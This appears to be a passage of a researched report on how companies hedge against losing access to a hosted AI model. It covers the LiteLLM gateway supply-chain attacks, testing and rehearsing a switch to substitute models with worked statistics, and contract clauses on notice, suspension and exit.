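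One host's copy of that Llama model did almost as well as the others on knowledge questions but much worse on multi-step reasoning. An insurer that tested it only on simple questions could miss the problem. More expensive hosts were faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy (the median correlation was 0.05).

The best choice of host also changed over time. He and colleagues looked for the cheapest host whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best and whose availability was above 90%. When they repeated their measurements, that host had changed in 4 of 17 combinations of model and task after 13 days, and in 2 of 18 over the next 30. Hosts left the market, limited traffic, recovered from outages or sometimes declined in quality.

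Even so, hosts chosen from one round of tests still met the accuracy standard in a later round in all nine cases that He and colleagues could compare. Repeating the tests every few weeks may therefore be enough, though nine cases is a small sample.

### Attacks on the gateway

A gateway that protects against the loss of one provider can itself become a single point of failure. In 2026, attackers twice got malicious code into releases of LiteLLM, one such gateway.

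The first attack was on March 24, when two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components.

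KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that on the afternoon of October 21, several labels of the official LiteLLM image, including `latest` and `main-stable`, pointed to infected copies. The malware collected keys for the AI providers from the gateway's database, along with many other passwords.

Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the PyPI version alone of the compromised LiteLLM release was downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach. As of October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach. Wang (2026) traced the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* to a master key published by mistake in May. LiteLLM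 had removed the file containing the key at the time but had not revoked the key.

These thefts are especially troublesome for a company that uses the gateway as a hedge, because the gateway holds a key for every provider it routes to. The company has to cancel all the keys, and until it installs new ones it may have no provider to fail over to.

Some precautions take little effort. A company can install a specific copy of the gateway, identified by its digital fingerprint, instead of whichever version is currently labeled `latest`. It can also wait a few days before installing routine updates, though this delays security fixes too. An emergency key kept outside the gateway would let the most important applications call a provider directly. Using a gateway run by another company, such as OpenRouter, avoids some of this maintenance but adds another company that could have an outage or close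 the account.

### How large companies use several providers

Most large companies already use more than one developer's models. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. It found that 81% of their companies used three or more model families, up from 68% in the previous survey. The Decoder points out that the firm is an investor in OpenAI.

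Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) found little switching between providers in an earlier survey of more than 150 technical leaders, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. They conducted it for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. According to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, 11% of teams had changed providers in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing.

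Costa's explanation is that companies add providers without dropping the old ones. That seems right, although the surveys asked different people at different times. Each survey also gave first place to a company its sponsor had invested in. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, while Menlo put Anthropic's market share at 32%, the largest of any provider. This is a reason to be wary of the market shares, but neither firm has such an obvious stake in how many providers a customer uses.

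Neither figure measures how many companies could keep working if they lost a provider. The 81% includes models that companies were only testing, according to the *Andreessen Horowitz survey on enterprise AI*. A company that uses GPT for customer chat, Claude for programming and Gemini for searching documents would count as using three families, yet losing any one would stop a service.

The US Defense Department had contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to Costa. Having contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI didn't make the Claude-based workflows in Palantir's Maven portable.

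Some companies have designed their systems to make switching providers easier. JPMorgan built a portal called LLM Suite, which serves more than 200,000 employees and can use models from different outside providers. Its chief data and analytics officer said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider," according to Costa. Goldman Sachs' internal assistant can use models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which the bank describes as a way to reduce its dependence on one vendor. Morgan Stanley instead built a close partnership with OpenAI.

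A company can also end up with several providers because it wants the best model for each task. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, originally used only OpenAI's models. In its own tests in 2025, Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis, so Harvey now routes tasks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If Google withdrew Gemini, Harvey would already have accounts and working connections with the other two providers, though its drafting might get worse.

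In Europe, the June suspension gave companies another reason to spread their risk. The following week, Marchandon interviewed executives for the Reuters article *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Siemens said it used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron alongside other American and European models. Cedrik Neike, who runs its Digital Industries business, said companies need flexibility and should not confuse sovereignty with self-sufficiency. The French telecommunications company Orange said its infrastructure could run any open-source model, including Chinese ones, and that Europe needed AI that would "never be switched off on a whim."

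These companies have more options than one that relies on a single American provider. But the executives described which models they used, and the article gives no example of a company moving a running service to another provider during the suspension. Renault listed DeepSeek among its suppliers but said it was not yet using it in a meaningful way.

A second provider also creates continuing work. Costa notes that each provider needs its own security review and data agreement, and each reports usage and spending in a different format. The company also has to keep its prompts working on both models and check that the second is good enough.

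## Testing a substitute model and rehearsing the switch

Public benchmarks can help a company draw up a shortlist of substitutes, but they can't show that a model will do the company's own work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat the earlier GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of AI agents. On 711 private business workflows, however, its success rate was 62.0%, against 65.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. Toloka, which sells model evaluations, gave each model five attempts at every workflow and counted an attempt as a success only if it left the database exactly as an expert had specified.

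GPT-5.6 usually found the right information but then took extra actions or recorded a wrong value. In one travel cancellation, a model calculated that the customer was owed $662 but refunded $697. Toloka tested the two generations months apart, so it couldn't rule out a hidden change in how OpenAI ran them.

A public ranking would not have revealed the drop. Toloka's scores for 17 other models broadly agreed with a public index of agent ability, but individual models typically scored about nine points higher or lower than the index predicted. That is more than twice the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

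### What an average score hides

A newer model can score higher on average than an older one but do worse on some questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a decline as reliable only if the success rate on a question fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. The average rose in six of their nine comparisons, but in those six, the newer model did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of questions. They chose benchmarks that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the models, so the share may be lower on easy work.

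Running each question once would have missed most of the reliable declines. When Xu and Wu randomly drew one answer per model for each question, only 87 of the 202 declines showed up as a right answer turning wrong. Another 88 answers turned from right to wrong on questions with no reliable decline.

Some failures come from formatting. On an instruction-following test, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when the grader required the exact format, but only 0.04 points below when it ignored surface differences. A person reading the answers might never notice the difference, but a program that expects a fixed format would fail more often.

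*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes several such differences at Verint, a customer service software company that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering product handling 5.3 million chats a month. The team dropped two of the 11 candidates, both open-weight OpenAI models, because neither could consistently produce the XML structure the product required. On one set of questions, Amazon's Nova Lite answered "I don't know" 10.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. The median answer from Nova Pro, another Amazon model, was 18 words long, compared with about 108 for Claude 3 Haiku.

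Switching models can also change tool calls, sometimes for the better. In Toloka's airline workflows, GPT-5.5 often sent requests to a ticketing system in the wrong format, and GPT-5.6 made this mistake much less often. GPT-5.6 completed fewer workflows overall, but a company that monitored only tool errors would have seen an improvement.

Testing a substitute model would take less work if customers could predict which answers it will get wrong and check only those. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested signals for predicting such errors after updates to small open-weight models. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions but often missed errors in code, and no signal worked best in every case. Some signals also required access to a model's internals, which customers of hosted models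 don't have.

### Moving the prompts

Developers usually refine a prompt until it works on one model, so a substitute starts at a disadvantage. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Tursio, whose search product turns questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. For example, when a user asked how something changed "over time", it did not infer that it should sort the results. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read.

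With new prompts that spelled out the rules, GPT-4.1 again scored 100% on the test suite that had exposed the faults. Testing it on new questions might have revealed more.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers adapted prompts for extracting product details from a catalog to different models. Instructions about the task itself carried over well, but those about output format and each provider's conventions needed work. Adapting the text prompts raised F1, an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed and wrong details, by 0.5 to 1.5 points on five models. Manual adaptation took about 60 person-days per model, and the researchers' software reduced that to two.

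For the two Claude models, though, adapting the prompts added about half a point and roughly tripled the cost of each request. A company that needs a substitute for only a few weeks might be better off keeping its old prompt.

Other results on reusing prompts across models are mixed. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the losses common and severe, and offer a tool to fix them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that accuracy fell by only 1.4% on average when models received prompts optimized for other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), reused prompts helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that, on programming tasks, models gained an average of 3.5 points from their own prompts and 1.3 from other models' prompts. Casey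 and colleagues tried several rewrites for one of their chosen models, and none was clearly better than the prompt written for Claude.

A prompt written for the substitute model usually works better than one written for the old model, but the old prompt is often good enough. It makes sense to try the old prompt first, fix any formatting errors, and rewrite the rest only if the substitute fails the test.

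### Running the test

The insurer from earlier sections could begin with a random sample of real claims, each paired with a summary that its staff have approved. It should add rare but costly cases, and claims that a cautious model might refuse to summarize, such as those describing violent injuries. As with routing, it can send all of these claims only to providers allowed to receive the data.

The insurer then sets the largest drop it will accept, before seeing any results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying this limit to a practical consequence. If the insurer processes 1,000 claims a day and its staff can correct 50 more bad summaries a day, the limit is five percentage points.

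The limit on acceptable decline affects which models pass. Casey and colleagues rejected Google's Gemma 3 27B because they couldn't be confident that it improved on the old model. Its worst plausible decline, based on their 90% intervals, was 4.75 points on one test set and 0.7 on the other, so it would have met a five-point limit on both. Requiring an improvement is reasonable for a permanent replacement but too strict for an emergency one.

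The insurer then runs both models on the same claims and grades the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. If it uses another AI model as the grader, it also has to check the grader. Casey and colleagues had three people review a sample of answers. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader had accepted 5 of the 14 answers that these reviewers judged wrong.

If the substitute fails, the insurer can revise the prompt using some of the claims and run the deciding test on others. Otherwise the prompt may work only on the claims used to revise it. The insurer should keep the last prompt that passed, in case a later change makes the results worse.

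The insurer needs to repeat the test whenever either model changes. An update to the main model can widen the gap between them even if the substitute stays the same, and the substitute's provider may retire it too.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the main model succeeds on 92% of tasks and the substitute on 89%. The drop is three points, within the limit of five, but a different sample of tasks would have given a somewhat different result. If each model gets its own random sample of n tasks, the standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

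standard error = √(0.92 × 0.08 / n + 0.89 × 0.11 / n)

With 400 tasks per model, the standard error is 2.07 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed drop, so it runs from −1.1 to 7.1 points. The substitute might be anywhere from about one point better than the main model to seven points worse, so it has not passed. With 2,000 tasks per model, the interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points and the substitute passes.

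Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) states that the upper end of the 95% interval must lie below a limit fixed in advance. Companies can easily make the mistake of testing for a significant difference instead. With 400 tasks, the difference isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but that only means the test was too small to settle the question.

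Running both models on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. Hard claims tend to be hard for both models, and using the same claims removes the risk that one model happens to get an easier set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty. The results for 400 shared tasks might look like this (the numbers are invented to match the success rates above):

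| | Substitute right | Substitute wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main model right | 348 | 20 |
| Main model wrong | 8 | 24 |

The models disagree on 28 tasks, or 7%. If d is the share of tasks on which they disagree, the standard error becomes

standard error = √((d − 0.03²) / n)

With d at 0.07 and 400 tasks, it is 1.31 points and the interval reaches 5.6, which is still slightly too high. The number of tasks needed to bring it under 5 depends on how often the models disagree:

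| Share of tasks on which the models disagree | Shared tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 3% (the substitute fails every task the main model fails) | 280 |
| 7% (the example above) | 664 |
| 17% (the two models' failures are unrelated) | 1,648 |

When the models' failures are unrelated, testing them on the same tasks takes 1,648 tasks per model, as many as testing them on separate samples. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the number of tasks a paired test needs depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the tasks are.

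These minimums assume the observed drop is exactly three points. If the true drop is three points, the substitute will fail about half the time because the sample will show a larger drop. For an 80% chance of passing, the insurer needs about twice as many tasks, or roughly 1,360 at 7% disagreement.

Running 400 tasks five times each shows how consistent a model is on those tasks, but the sample is still 400 tasks, not 2,000, because the repeated runs add no new kinds of insurance claim. Toloka therefore averaged its five attempts at each workflow into one result. Fifty near-identical claims from one storm also provide less information than 50 unrelated ones.

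Rare, serious errors need a separate check. If the substitute makes no dangerous mistakes in 400 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, using the rule of thumb that the upper 95% confidence limit is 3 divided by the number of tasks. At 1,000 claims a day, that rate would mean seven or eight dangerous mistakes.

### When both models fail together

In the 400-task example, the main model fails 32 tasks, and the substitute gets only 8 of them right. If the models' errors were unrelated, it would get about 28 right. This overlap matters when the insurer switches because the main model handles a new type of claim badly, or when it uses one model to check the other. It matters little during an ordinary outage, when the insurer just needs the substitute's overall success rate to be high enough.

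*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

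More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed only about two percentage points more often on the smaller of the two leaderboards. On the larger one, after also adjusting for shared architecture, they agreed about seven points more often. A second provider therefore helps much more against a suspension than against wrong answers.

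Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a grader inflates the scores of less accurate models, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. An insurer that used its main model to grade the substitute could easily approve a bad one.

Later work finds the same pattern in forecasting and law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

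Providers can also become unavailable together. If each of two providers has a 5% chance per year of a long withdrawal, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If two of those five percentage points come from a government order that would affect both providers, the chance is about 2.1%, more than eight times as high. Any such number is a guess, because June's order covered only one company, but two American providers clearly share this risk.

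A Chinese provider would not fall under the same orders, but Chinese regulators have also been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, according to Waehner's *Why Enterprises Need a Multi-Model AI Strategy*. Using two providers under different governments is probably still safer than using two under the same one, unless one government retaliates against the other's restrictions.

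Waehner recommends that the most critical processes also have a fallback that uses no AI, such as fixed rules or human staff. This avoids the weaknesses that the models share. According to the insurer's inventory, however, its claims team could read the claims themselves for only about three days.

### Rehearsing the switch

Offline tests don't show whether the switch itself will work. A rehearsal, unlike Merritt Baer's "kill test", blocks the main model in production for a set time so that real requests go to the substitute. Waehner argues for treating this kind of preparation as disaster recovery and budgeting for it accordingly.

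The insurer could start by sending the substitute model a small share of one application's requests, then work up to sending all of them for two hours on a busy weekday. Beforehand, it would write down which results would make it stop early and name someone with the authority to stop the test.

The insurer should block the model in a way that matches the withdrawal it is preparing for. The gateway can imitate a retired model by returning a 404 error, or an outage by leaving requests unanswered until they time out. To imitate Belo's suspension, the insurer has to block the whole account, including conversation histories and any other models from the same provider.

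Recovery time runs from the block until the application works correctly again, which may be well after the first request reaches the substitute. Staff also grade a random sample of the substitute's answers. With 200 answers and an 89% success rate, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points. A sample this size is enough to catch a broken tool or a missing instruction, but the larger offline test is still needed to judge a five-point limit.

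The insurer should record the cost per completed task, including retries and longer answers. Sol used 36% more tokens (the units of text providers charge for) than GPT-5.5 with the same prompts on one of Xu and Wu's benchmarks. Two hours may be too short to reach a daily quota or a monthly spending cap, so the insurer should work out how much of each a 19-day withdrawal would use.

Rate limits will seem less restrictive in a rehearsal than in a large withdrawal that affects many customers, so the insurer should aim to finish the rehearsal well below its limit.

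To switch back to the main model, an organization sends it a small share of requests, checks the answers and then sends it the rest. An agent that began a task on the substitute should finish it there, so that it doesn't repeat a payment after the switch.

The insurer needs to decide in advance what counts as failing. Its limits might be these (again invented):

| Measure | The rehearsal fails if |
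|---|---|
| Recovery time | Customer chat is down for more than 1 hour |
| Quality | Graders accept fewer than 80% of sampled answers |
| Cost | 19 days at this rate would exceed the emergency budget |
| Rate limits | The second provider still rejects more than 1% of requests after retries |
| Side effects | Any customer receives a duplicate payment or message |
| Restoration | The main model is not back in full use within 1 hour of the end |

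It should also count as a failure if the switch works only because one engineer remembered an unwritten step.

In the earlier break-even formula, the results can replace guesses for the time it takes to switch (s) and the share of revenue still lost with the substitute (r).

A company that takes the same measurements during real outages as in rehearsals can rehearse less often. Waehner cites the internet-testing company Ookla, which analyzed user reports about four AI assistants in the United States and counted 51 days with significant disruptions in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. But a short outage won't show how the company would cope with a suspended account, or whether the substitute would work well enough for weeks.

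## Contract terms on notice, suspension and exit

A company's contract determines how much warning it gets before a provider withdraws a model, whether it keeps paying in the meantime and when it can leave. A customer that accepts a provider's standard terms has little protection on any of these points.

### What the standard terms allow

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving the customer. It can suspend access without a notice period on grounds including an attack on its services, a breach of its usage policy, a legal prohibition and "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services." Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer and restore access, but accepts no liability for losses caused by the suspension.

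The legal ground covers an order like June's. The usage policy ground probably covers Belo's suspension in April, even though that seems to have been a false alarm, because Anthropic only has to "reasonably" believe that the customer broke the rules. *Unilateral Suspension Right*, by the tracking service ConductAtlas, counts similar clauses at 263 of the 352 platforms it follows. Its examples include a Tinder clause about discount coupons, so the true number is probably lower.

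Even a customer that proved a breach of contract would recover little. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, which are the main losses when a provider withdraws a model. They cap any other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap and also excludes lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence. OpenAI can suspend a customer for a breach, to deal with a security emergency, or if "required to do so by law". Unlike Anthropic, it has no general right to end the agreement early without a reason. The customer can leave if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", but has only five business days to decide. The current version, dated January 1, 2026, keeps this right, according to ConductAtlas.

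Leaving may not save the customer any money. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer that leaves must immediately pay any unpaid minimum commitment unless it ends the agreement "for cause", a term the agreement doesn't define. A customer that left because OpenAI had removed an important feature might have to argue about whether the removal counted as cause.

Google Cloud (2025) promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, unless it offers a materially similar replacement. The promise applies to generative AI on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building with models, according to *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* (Google Cloud, 2025). But Google could argue that a newer Gemini model is materially similar to the one it replaces. It can also give less notice to comply with the law, address a security risk or avoid a "substantial economic or material technical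 burden."

Google also gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy before suspending them. A similar rule at Anthropic might have prevented Belo's outage. However, Google's next clause allows immediate suspension for breaking any of a list of restrictions that includes the acceptable use policy, so customers can't count on the 24 hours. These terms date from October 2025, and ConductAtlas recorded changes on September 3, 2026, including to the rules on immediate suspension.

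Legal action would usually come too late to restore access. June's suspension lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic's customers must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before they can begin arbitration, although they can ask a court for an injunction sooner. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the informal stage lasts 60 days.

### How firm the notice periods are

The notice a customer gets before a model is retired depends on the seller as well as the model. In 2025, Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice for generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, while OpenAI now promises six months to customers who buy directly. DigitalOcean, another cloud company that sells access to models, gives 14 days, though it may adjust this to match the schedules of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Google usually publishes a retirement date when it releases a stable model,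 according to Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*.

| Seller | Published minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialized variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google Cloud | 12 months, unless it offers a similar replacement |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models (2025) | 60 days for generally available models |
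| DigitalOcean | 14 days, with possible adjustments for other developers' models |

Google's contract includes its 12-month notice period, while Anthropic states its 60-day period on a documentation page. Anthropic's terms don't list that page as part of the agreement, and they replace "all other understandings" about the service. A customer would therefore have trouble enforcing the 60 days unless its own signed contract included them.

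Anthropic has shortened its notice period once. In 2024, it promised at least six months' notice before retiring most models, and it guaranteed each new model until a stated date at least a year after launch. It gave 181 days' notice for Claude 3 Sonnet in January 2025, but only 76 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that August. Customers who had adopted Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the earlier policy got less than half the notice Anthropic had promised.

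Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each new model (June 9, 2027 for Fable 5) but labels these dates tentative. The dates cover only retirement, so they don't protect customers against a suspension.

OpenAI's notice periods have changed too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed only chat, coding and research models as examples of the specialized variants that get three months' notice. By November, OpenAI had added image models to this group. On November 10, it gave three months' notice for one image model, although it had given six months for older ones in June.

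On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, giving 92 days' notice. These models don't resemble the specialized variants in OpenAI's examples, so the six-month minimum seems to apply. A developer on OpenAI's forum objected that the shutdown came "without required notice."

An OpenAI customer may have a better legal argument than an Anthropic customer for enforcing the notice period. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match its documentation in all material respects. The notice policy is in its public documentation, so a customer could argue that the six months' notice is binding. But OpenAI can change the documentation, and it also allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

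### Clauses a buyer can ask for

A negotiated promise is safest in a document that both sides sign. Anthropic's terms require both sides' signatures for any amendment that Anthropic doesn't make on its own, so a salesperson's assurance isn't enough. At OpenAI, a signed order form takes priority over the standard agreement, and most later updates to that agreement don't affect the form, though updates needed to comply with the law can.

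The objections in this table are the ones a provider is likely to raise, and the numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | Purpose | Likely objection | Workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named model version | Prevents unannounced changes in behavior | The provider needs to fix safety flaws | The provider keeps the version for 12 months but can make urgent fixes if it reports them |
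| Notice period | Gives the customer time to test a replacement | Old models occupy expensive hardware | Six months' notice, with paid dedicated capacity if the customer needs longer |
| Substitution with a quality floor | Keeps the service running at an acceptable standard | The provider can't guarantee results on private tasks | The customer tests and approves a named substitute in advance |
| Export of prompts and logs | Lets the customer rebuild the service elsewhere | Logs may reveal how the provider detects abuse | The customer gets its own content and usage records, even during a suspension |
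| Transition help | Speeds up the move to another provider | The provider would be helping a competitor | 90 days of help at an agreed hourly rate |
| Fee suspension | Stops charges for a service the customer can't use | The provider has reserved capacity for the customer | Fees stop after three days |
| Right to leave after an outage | Frees the customer from its commitment | Customers could use a brief outage to escape a bad deal | The right begins after 10 consecutive days, whatever the cause |

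Limited hardware is a valid objection to keeping old models available, since Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Letting customers pay for the capacity is a reasonable compromise because they cover the cost of keeping the old model. OpenAI already offers this to some developers after a model's shutdown date, but they must arrange it through the company's sales team.

The notice period should match the time the customer needs to migrate. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* suggests asking what the company would need from its provider to switch within 90 to 180 days. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would be too short for a company that needs that long. Longer notice doesn't guarantee that a company will migrate in time, as the open-source projects that missed OpenAI's deadlines showed.

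The quality floor needs an agreed test, or the two sides will argue about what counts as comparable. The insurer could reuse the claims and the five-point limit from its own trial. Without a floor, a substitution clause might let the provider replace an expensive model with a much weaker one.

Customers should collect exports regularly while the service is working. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days after the agreement ends, with some exceptions. Morgan Lewis also recommends covering test sets, safety rules and search indexes.

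A suspension like Belo's calls for another clause. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets OpenAI ask the customer to suspend a user who breaks the rules, and close that user's account itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. A buyer could ask for the same terms in other contracts, with a named contact and human review within a few hours. The provider will want to be able to stop an attack immediately, so a fair compromise would let it block the user or API key involved at once, and the whole organization only if that failed.

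Some buyers also try to raise the liability cap. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a "supercap", set at a multiple of the ordinary limit, for losses such as those from data breaches. A buyer could ask for a supercap on losses from wrongful suspension, but it would help only if the contract also allowed claims for lost profits or the cost of a substitute.

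### When the law interrupts the service

Ordinary contracts deal poorly with service interruptions that have a legal cause. Most technology contracts provide for the vendor's own negligence and for natural disasters, but a government order aimed at the vendor is neither, according to a July 2026 analysis for Terms.Law by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov.

Under an uptime guarantee, the provider promises that a service will be available for, say, 99.9% of each month, and credits the customer's future bills if it falls short. A 19-day outage in a 30-day month would leave availability at 37%. But Tokmakov notes that most such guarantees exclude downtime caused by law or a government order, so the customer would receive no credit under them if that was why the service went down.

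June's suspension might not have counted as downtime even without that exclusion. Anthropic's other models still worked, so a guarantee based only on whether the API was responding could still have been met. A customer that depends on a particular model needs a guarantee that covers that model.

A force majeure clause excuses a party that can't perform because of events outside its control. Tokmakov describes customers arguing that a clause listing earthquakes and wars doesn't cover actions by regulators. That argument would be weak against Anthropic, whose clause covers any "circumstances beyond its reasonable control," and against OpenAI, whose clause specifically mentions "governmental action."

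A customer whose staff were all American might have had a better argument in June. The order covered only foreign nationals, so the customer could argue that Anthropic had chosen to suspend it. Anthropic would reply that it couldn't tell which users were American, and that its terms also allow suspension when serving a customer would become much more expensive. Even if the customer won, the exclusion of lost profits would leave it with little compensation.

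A force majeure clause may also excuse the provider from providing the service without excusing the customer from paying. OpenAI's clause begins "Except for payment obligations", and ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) confirms that the current version keeps this wording. A customer with a minimum spending commitment might therefore have to pay for a period when a government order kept it from using the service.

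Terms.Law proposes a compromise in which a legal interruption earns the customer no service credits but counts toward its right to end the contract. If the interruption lasts long enough, fees also stop. Providers may find this easier to accept than damages, because they lose only income for a service they aren't delivering.

### A 19-day suspension under two contracts

Suppose the insurer had negotiated the clauses in the table above, prepaid Anthropic $365,000 for 2026, or $1,000 a day, and moved its claims software to Fable 5 when the model came out. Suppose also that Opus 4.8 had failed the insurer's test for this task and no other Claude model met the quality floor. Day 1 in the table is June 13, the first full day without Fable 5.

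| Date | Event | Standard terms | Negotiated contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Access ends at 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic makes reasonable efforts to notify the insurer | Anthropic must explain the suspension within 24 hours |
| June 13 (day 1) | Other Claude models still work | The insurer can use one, with no promise about quality | Anthropic must offer a substitute that meets the floor, but has none |
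| June 15 (day 3) | The first working day begins | The insurer relies on its own copies and whatever it can download | Anthropic must supply the insurer's prompts and logs |
| June 16 (day 4) | Talks with the government stall | The insurer has no right to stop paying | Fees stop |
| June 22 (day 10) | Fable 5 is still unavailable | The insurer can leave, with no right to a refund for the outage | The insurer can leave at the end of the day with a $199,000 refund |
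| July 1 (day 19) | Access returns | The insurer has no right to compensation | If it stayed, it gets back $15,000 |

The $199,000 covers the seven days from June 16 to June 22, when fees had stopped, and the remaining 192 days of the year. The $15,000 covers June 16 to June 30.

If Opus 4.8 had met the quality floor, the insurer would have switched to it on the first day and kept paying, which would have been better for both sides. But a floor set too low forces the insurer to accept and pay for a poor substitute, and one set too high gives the provider little reason to agree to the clause.

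The money is small compared with the possible loss. In the earlier example of a service earning $200,000 a day, 19 days without a hedge cost $2.28 million, and a payment equal to the full $365,000 cap would cover only 16% of that. Better terms can stop a company from paying for a service it can't use and free that money for other uses, but only a working substitute would prevent most of the loss.

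Setting the date when a customer gains the right to exit also involves a trade-off. An insurer that left on day 10 would have begun a permanent migration nine days before Fable 5 came back. With a 30-day threshold, it would have had no right to leave. The contract could let the customer exit at any time from day 10 until 30 days after service returns, so that it doesn't have to decide during the outage.

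Fee suspension and exit rights matter most to customers with prepaid balances or minimum commitments. Customers who pay only for what they use gain less from these clauses, because they owe nothing for requests they don't send and Anthropic's standard terms already let them leave at any time.

### When a company promises more than its supplier does

Many companies use hosted models in products they sell. Suppose a software firm sells a claims tool built on Fable 5 to 40 insurers for $5,000 a month each. Its contracts promise a 25% credit if the tool is available less than 95% of the month, and let the insurers leave after 10 days without service. A 19-day suspension would cost the firm $50,000 in credits and put $200,000 of monthly revenue at risk. Under the standard terms, the firm could recover nothing from Anthropic for the suspension.

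Terms.Law recommends that a software firm match its customer contract to its supplier contract, so that anything that excuses the supplier also excuses the firm. Insurers' lawyers may want the firm to remain liable even when its supplier is excused. National Law Review, advising buyers, argues that a vendor should accept responsibility for its subcontractors because it is in the best position to check them. In practice, the party with the least bargaining power is likely to bear the loss.

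The software firm can reduce the conflict by promising a function instead of a model. If its contract calls for claims summaries that meet an agreed standard, it can switch to GPT-5.5 without breaking its promise. Tokmakov thinks permission to substitute models was the most valuable contract language in June, because businesses that had it kept operating. He gives no examples, and Anthropic's direct customers needed no special clause to switch to Opus 4.8. But his point makes sense for a firm whose customers had paid for a product built on a named model.

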